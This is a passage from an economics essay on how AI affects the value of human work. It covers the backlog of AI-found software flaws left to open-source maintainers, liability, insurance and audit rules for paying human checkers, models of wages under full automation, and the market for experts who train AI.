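|---|---|
| Possible flaws that AI found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
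| Findings that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Findings that maintainers received, with or without a review | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Anthropic has hired six security firms to reproduce each problem AI finds and judge how serious it is, and it calls human review "the rate limiting step". So AI's discoveries have created paid work for people who can verify them. Fixing the problems is a second backlog, since maintainers have patched only about 12 percent of those reported to them.

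*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by the security company VulnCheck, reaches a bleaker conclusion using Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks the findings down into 217 fixed flaws and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. In the two months before VulnCheck's review, the ledger gained only 15 fixes, while the number of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000.

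The ledger seems to lag behind the dashboard, which counts almost three times as many patches on the same date. VulnCheck itself found 442 published vulnerability records that it could attribute to Anthropic, so 217 is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the count also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

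The backlog of unpatched flaws is still growing, according to Anthropic's own figures. The dashboard showed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, according to a May post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). The share of reported flaws with a patch has since doubled, but the number without one has risen from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

Some of those reports don't warrant a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without an outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed a batch of 34 reports. He rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had yet to decide on nine. Anthropic claims that 94 percent of findings are real, but that figure covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed, so VulnCheck is a bit unfair to argue that the curl results cast doubt on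 it. The results do show how the work of checking can move from the company that runs the AI to a maintainer who may be unpaid.

The load on maintainers has grown quickly. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security messages a month and now gets about 70 (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). In May, Techzine reported that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

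Companies that sell their software seem to have coped better. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. This fits the externality argument, because these companies lose customers if their products are unsafe. But they also have more staff and full control over their own code, which could explain the difference too.

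The harm from the backlog is less clear. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it tracked, so the average unpatched flaw may not matter much. But most of the unpatched flaws are still secret, and attackers with similar AI could find them too.

Some large companies have started paying for repairs. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat backed Lightwell with $5 billion. The project is aimed at the open-source software that Red Hat's business customers use. Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies, had processed over 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches by June, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). Quincy Castro of Chainguard, which leads Athena, told Poireault that banks had approached it because AI was finding flaws they were "not equipped to fix".

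By comparison, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security. Split evenly among the 680 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws, that would be about $18,000 each, enough to pay an engineer for only a few months. So an engineer who repairs software can earn a good salary at Red Hat, whose customers pay for the work, and almost nothing for the same work at a project with no customers.

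Athena also uses AI, so some of the repair work may soon get much cheaper. Somebody would then need to check the patches as well as the reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Such filtering saves maintainers a lot of time, but they have no easy way to charge for the time they still spend.

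### Can customers solve the problem themselves?

Optimists think that customers, contracts and reputation will make companies pay for safety without any new rules. Their case is stronger than it may look, because checking can pay even if the company bears only part of the loss. In the example, bearing $750 of the $2,000 loss is enough. Suppose the company bears $400, customers bear $600 and outsiders bear $1,000. If customers insist on a contract that compensates them, the company's share rises to $1,000. It would then gain $40 from the check, so it buys one. This also makes the outsiders safer, although nobody negotiated for them.

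Catalini and colleagues add that checking can give a company a lasting advantage. For example, a payments company that has investigated fraud for years can recognise new fraud more cheaply than a newcomer. This advantage gives the company a selfish reason to employ skilled investigators, but also a reason to keep its records secret, so other companies repeat mistakes it has already learned to avoid.

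The banks that asked for help with repairs fit the optimists' case, since they would be among the victims of an attack. Reputation is a less reliable incentive for caution when harm appears late or is hard to trace. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 because the Enron scandal ruined its reputation. Fear of that outcome hadn't stopped the firm from approving Enron's accounts.

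Markets will probably pay for plenty of people to check AI's work where its mistakes quickly hurt large customers who can identify the cause. They will pay for far fewer where the victims are scattered or never find out what went wrong.

### What different rules would do

The most direct remedy is to make companies liable for the harm their AI causes. How much this raises demand for checkers depends on whether the companies can pay damages and how they are insured.

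| Company's position | What the check saves it | Does it spend $30? |
|---|---|---|
| Liable for $400 | $16 | No |
| Liable for $2,000 and able to pay | $80 | Yes |
| Liable for $2,000 but owns only $400 | $16 | No |
| Insured for $2,000 at a flat premium | $0 | No |
| Insured for $2,000 at a premium that reflects the risk | $80 | Yes |

Liability is a weak deterrent for a small company that can go bankrupt, because the company can't lose more than it owns. It also does little if victims can't prove which system harmed them. Where liability does work, companies will pay more for people who prevent losses. They may also pay for people who prevent lawsuits without preventing losses. If courts excuse any company that followed a recognised procedure, the cheapest defence is to keep detailed records showing that it did.

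Compulsory insurance deals with the bankruptcy problem. In the example, a fair premium is $100 without the check and $20 with it, so even a company with few assets saves $80 on its premium by checking. Catalini and colleagues suggest requiring companies that use highly autonomous AI to buy such insurance or set aside capital in proportion to the harm they could do. They accept that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks. Under such a requirement, insurers would need to hire people who can inspect AI systems. But an insurer that can't tell good checking from bad may base its discounts on a questionnaire instead.

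Governments could also require an independent audit. Like a rule that requires human review, this creates jobs but doesn't give the company a reason to pay for good work. Suppose either the $30 check or a quick $5 signature that catches nothing would count as an audit. A company that bears $400 of the loss gets $16 of benefit from the real check, for a net cost of $14, so it buys the signature instead. The rule then greatly increases demand for people who are good at filling in forms, but not for skilled auditors.

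A regulator can change this by repeating some of the audits. If it rechecks one job in a hundred, a fine of more than $900 for a worthless audit makes a real one cheaper on average. The regulator needs its own skilled staff to do the rechecking. A standard for the share of errors an auditor must catch, like the one proposed for human overseers, would give them something to test against.

Large buyers can set conditions too. A government department could refuse to buy AI that hasn't passed an independent test, and Catalini and colleagues want democracies to set similar conditions on access to their markets. A supplier that would lose a big contract has a strong reason to comply, even if it would never have to pay for the harm. But if the buyer employs nobody who can judge the evidence, suppliers will compete to write the most impressive safety documents and will hire bid writers to do it.

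Public funding is the only one of these remedies that doesn't rely on companies to hire. Catalini and colleagues want governments to pay for shared records of AI failures, open tests and independent experts who look for flaws in widely used systems. This would raise demand for evaluators directly, even where nobody could trace the harm to a company. But their pay would depend on government budgets, and public bodies may keep losing their best people to AI companies.

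Governments could also pay for reports of software flaws without making software safer. A programme that pays experts for each flaw they find would mostly add to the backlog of reports that open-source maintainers already face. Paying maintainers to fix the flaws would do more good, and it would give them a wage for work that companies now use for free. The US government's Gold Eagle programme, which began in July 2026, is supposed to help with patching as well as reporting. Whether it makes repair skills more valuable will depend on how much of its money reaches the people who write and review patches.

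## Would any human skill keep its price if AI could do every task?

Paying maintainers to fix software makes repair skills more valuable only while AI can't write and check the patches without people. The same is true of any skill that gains value by complementing AI. The scarce checkers in the report-writing example earned $250 an hour, but if AI could check a report for $1, no customer would pay a person much more than $1 for the same check.

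Nobody knows how long any particular complement will last. But economists have worked out what would happen to pay if none of them lasted.

### Work for everyone, at the machine's price

People often say that comparative advantage will protect human work even if AI is better at everything. In trade theory, a country that is worse at making every product can still gain by making what it is least bad at, because the better country can't make everything at once. AI can't do everything at once either, because computing power is limited.

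Suppose AI needs 10 units of computing to do the translation a person does in an hour, and 400 units to do the negotiating she does in an hour. If a unit costs 10 cents, an hour of her translating saves $1 of computing and an hour of her negotiating saves $40, so she should negotiate even if AI is better at both.

So she still has work, and comparative advantage determines which job she does, but nobody will pay her more than $40 an hour, because AI would do the job for that. If computing becomes ten times cheaper and nothing else changes, the most she can earn falls to $4 an hour.

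### Work that growth depends on

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies this logic to a whole economy. He assumes that AI, together with machines for physical work, can eventually do all economically valuable work, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, so its price rises without limit if its supply doesn't expand. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people, science and national security. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. His examples include crafts, hospitality, design and the work of judges.

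Restrepo's main result is that AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. If AI produced all the energy and left all the housebuilding to people, energy would keep getting more plentiful while the number of new houses stayed the same. Houses would become so expensive that moving some computing from energy to housebuilding would be profitable.

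Once AI does all the bottleneck work, the highest wage a skill can earn is

wage = A × c

where c is the computing needed to do the worker's most computing-intensive task and A is what one unit of computing adds to output. People in supplementary jobs that AI leaves alone earn less than this. Employers haven't automated those jobs because human labour is cheaper, and if pay rose to the limit they would switch to AI. The fact that nobody has automated a job may therefore only mean that it pays badly.

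Labour's share of income can't exceed

H / (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing and H is the computing it would take to replace every worker. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all computers together perform about 10²¹. If replacing each of 5 billion workers takes 10¹⁷, labour's share could be at most half once computing has grown 500,000-fold. Another hundredfold increase would bring the limit down to about 1 percent.

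According to Restrepo's figures, computing grew a thousandfold from 1980 to 2007 and roughly another thousandfold since. At the recent pace, the 500,000-fold increase would take about 35 years. If AI can do a person's work with a thousandth of the computing a brain uses, the necessary increase would take about 16 years.

Workers' total pay can rise even if their share of output falls. If output grew a hundredfold while labour's share fell from 60 percent to 1 percent, total pay would rise by two-thirds. Restrepo argues that total wages would be higher than before AI. If 1,000 people could produce $50 million a year in a town without AI but earned less than that in the wider economy, output would rise if they moved there. An efficient economy must therefore pay them at least $50 million in total.

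This argument is weaker than it sounds. The town also needs land and energy, and Restrepo accepts that it might have to outbid the AI economy for them. *Discussion*, a published reply by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), points out that the comparison is with an economy that has no automation. It doesn't show that workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. Higher total pay also wouldn't protect any particular skill, since a radiologist could lose most of her pay while a waiter's goes up.

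### Wages can rise before they fall

Workers could fare much better during the transition to full automation than after it. 80,000 Hours describes a simulation by the research institute Epoch AI in which AI can do 10 percent of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them by the early 2030s. Average wages rise tenfold until about 2037, then fall to zero once AI has taken over the last tasks. If people remain necessary for just 1 percent of tasks, wages keep rising indefinitely, because everyone works on the tasks that still require people in an increasingly rich economy.

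Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reached a similar conclusion in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, AI automates simple tasks first and then more complex ones. Automation crowds people into fewer tasks, while investment gives them more capital to work with, so wages depend on which happens faster. If enough harder tasks always remain, wages may rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, wages collapse when AI reaches it, and they can start to fall earlier if automation outpaces investment.

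These models differ on how far wages fall. In Restrepo's model, wages never reach zero, because using computing instead of people always has a cost. But that result assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce inputs. If land or minerals also limit output, extra work of any kind adds less and less to it, and wages could fall much further.

Restrepo also distinguishes two ways of reaching that point. If computing is scarce, employers automate each task only when they can afford to, so wages change gradually. If computing is plentiful but AI can't yet do some tasks, employers automate each one as soon as AI can do it. In that case, people with the last unautomated skills earn a large premium and then lose it suddenly.

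Thompson and colleagues think limits on computing could hold automation back for a long time. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year from 1994 to 2003 but only 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2018, although the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. They also pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI scored 16 percent and the average person 62 percent. Later models soon scored far higher, which weakens that example. Their argument about cost is stronger, because AI can be able to do a job long before it can do it more cheaply than a person.

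### When the last few percent cost too much

People could also keep part of a task permanently because of cost. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that making AI fairly accurate is often cheap, while making it nearly perfect can cost many times more. Employers would then automate only part of the task and pay people to do the rest.

Suppose a firm spends $500,000 a year on a task, and an AI system becomes ten times as expensive each time the part of the task it leaves undone shrinks tenfold. The invented numbers below show what the firm saves if it pays the system's full cost and if 100 such firms share that cost.

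| Share of the task AI does | Yearly cost of the system | Net saving, one firm alone | Net saving per firm, 100 firms sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100,000 | $350,000 | $449,000 |
| 99% | $1 million | −$505,000 | $485,000 |
| 99.9% | $10 million | −$9.5 million | $399,500 |

A firm acting alone automates 90 percent of the task and keeps people for the rest. When firms share the cost of automation, they automate 99 percent, which cuts the human share of the task from 10 percent to 1 percent.

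Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied their model to 420 visual tasks, using accuracy requirements from a survey of 3,778 experts. If each firm builds its own system, automation is worthwhile for only about 11 percent of this work, measured by pay. That share rises substantially when many firms share one system, and firms that adopt it typically leave only a small part of the task to people. The costs of general-purpose models are already spread over millions of users, so the case for lasting partial automation looks weaker for office work than the 11 percent figure suggests.

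The work left to humans here also differs from the 1 percent of tasks in Epoch's simulation that AI can't do at any price, because a better system could do it but costs too much. That limits how far pay can rise, though the limit could be high. In the example, pay could rise about twentyfold before firms moved to the system in the next row of the table.

### What only a person can supply

The limit disappears if buyers won't accept AI at any price. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where people pay partly to see humans struggle. A robot that scored more goals would not be a substitute for a human player.

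Restrepo doubts that many services are like this. He asks whether people would still insist on a human therapist if an AI system worked like a team of the world's best therapists, had complete information about the client and was always available. He thinks enough computing could make up for the missing human touch, though that much computing may be too expensive to be practical.

Both are probably right about their own examples. A patient who wants to feel less anxious may accept whatever works, while a football fan wants human players to win. If customers always spent 5 percent of their income on things only people can supply, labour's share of income could never fall below 5 percent, and total pay for that work would rise with the economy.

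Most of that money could still go to a few stars, because millions of people can watch the same match. Thompson and colleagues also note that people may want to work for its own sake once their basic needs are met. That would keep people painting and teaching, but it would lower the pay, because many would do the work for little or nothing.

### The market for expert knowledge

AI companies already pay experts to help AI take over the experts' work. For work that no automatic test can score, such as a financial analysis or an advert, these companies pay professionals to write high-quality sample answers, grade AI's attempts and list the criteria for good work.

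Mercor, one of several companies that recruit these experts, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to figures from The Information cited in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). About 91 percent came from companies that develop AI models, and Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its network has more than five million experts, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.

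AI training work can pay experts well, but rates vary widely between platforms. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, and AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* lists $80 to $90 an hour for a geophysicist to design and review tests. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026, and found that typical offers in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another.

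Few people seem to make a full living from this work. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026). Two-thirds of its revenue, divided among that many people over 26 weeks, comes to roughly $525 a week each. The article describes a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her marketing work to AI. Mercor hired her to write example questions, ideal answers and grading criteria. The project stopped two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later.

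Catalini and colleagues call the long-run worry the "Codifier's Curse". Experts turn their experience into data used to train their replacements, so they sell that experience once instead of every year.

Suppose 1,000 specialists each earn an extra $20,000 a year from a skill and expect that to continue for ten years. The skill is worth $200,000 to each of them, or $200 million in total. An AI company hires ten of them for 500 hours each at $400 an hour, for a total of $2 million. If AI then supplies the skill to everyone, those ten have earned about as much as they will lose, while the other 990 lose $200,000 each.

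None of the ten specialists made a mistake by accepting, because if one had refused, the company would have hired someone else and she would have lost the premium anyway. The company gets the skill for 1 percent of what it was worth to the specialists because they compete to sell it. Someone with a skill that nobody else had could hold out for much more.

The curse is also weaker for knowledge that goes out of date. A tax lawyer can explain new rules every year, whereas a translator's knowledge of grammar hardly changes. Experts also have plenty left to sell, since Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that public tests of AI agents covered only 924 of 18,797 work tasks. This count probably overstates the remaining market because it leaves out private tests and training data, and Mercor has an interest in selling more of both.

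Experts may get a smaller share of any remaining growth. Mercor expects its gross margin, the share of revenue it keeps after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 56 percent in 2030, which would leave at most 44 percent of revenue for contractors. Mercor has also bought a company that builds simulated software environments, where AI can learn by practising instead of relying on human graders.

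### What mathematicians still expect to sell

Mathematics has gone further in this direction than perhaps any other profession. In February 2026, the mathematician Martin Hairer said the field was "quite 'safe'", as quoted in Computational Complexity (2026). In October, OpenAI released its hundreds of results. A month before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, estimated that people and AI would prove it together around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). If experts this good can be so wrong about their own field, career advice that depends on what AI won't be able to do in ten years deserves little confidence.

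In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions. About 70 percent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Nearly all answered before OpenAI's October release. The researchers call the survey an informal temperature check. It spread through mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It also measures intentions, so it can't show how many people will leave.

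Respondents disagreed about what would still be worth paying for. One thought that mathematicians used to both solve problems and explain the solutions, and that only the explaining would be left, so specialising in teaching might give better job security. Another doubted that anyone would pay large numbers of people to make sense of AI's proofs, and suspected that the idea came mostly from professors with permanent jobs. A third pointed out that a university could give a professor $2,000 worth of AI instead of a postdoc who costs $40,000 a year.

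Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT are more hopeful. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), they expect mathematicians to choose and rank questions, interpret AI's results for other people, apply mathematics in areas such as AI safety, and teach. They note that universities kept their lecturers when excellent lectures appeared online. Some donors have also given money that universities can spend only on academic mathematics, which would support mathematicians' posts whatever AI can do.

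The argument that the real product of mathematics is understanding is older than AI. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who said the field produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. At an MIT panel in November, Tristan Buckmaster said that "for math to be important, it has to have human understanding" (Chu, 2026, *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*).

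This is a good reason to value human understanding, but not yet a reason to expect good pay for it. AI can explain theorems too, and some of the survey's respondents already ask it questions they would once have saved for their advisers. If thousands of people who used to prove theorems turn to explaining them, competition will push pay down further. Litt (2026) argues in *A beginning for mathematics* that whether human understanding keeps growing depends on how universities and other institutions adapt, as well as on how good AI gets.

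Employers also used to judge mathematicians by their theorems. One respondent asked how hiring committees would recognise ability if AI could reproduce a candidate's papers. Etingof and Gerovitch would rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations. Mathematicians who can explain their ideas live and answer hard questions may therefore gain an advantage in hiring, even if nobody pays for the explanations.

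### Ability, law, taste and ownership

We can tell what protects a skill by imagining that AI could do the work perfectly and for free tomorrow. Someone who checks whether Lean code states the right theorem would lose her income. A judge would keep her income until the law changed, a footballer as long as fans wanted human players, and a professor in a donor-funded post until the money ran out.

Dominski and colleagues rated whether people have an advantage in a task because it requires physical presence, personal trust, legal authority or tacit expert judgment. Better AI and robots could remove much of the advantage in presence and judgment, but trust depends partly on people's preferences, and lawmakers decide who holds legal authority.

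Ownership can provide an income without any skill. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to whoever owns the computing. He suggests that governments could redistribute it as a universal income, or treat computing as a public resource and share the returns. A person with a large enough share could live well even if her skills had lost their price.

But laws and ownership depend on politics, and Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI could become rich enough to dominate it. Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the world he describes nobody would miss them. A strike in that world would achieve very little. Workers will probably find it easier to win laws that reserve jobs for people, or a share of the income from computing, while employers still need their work.
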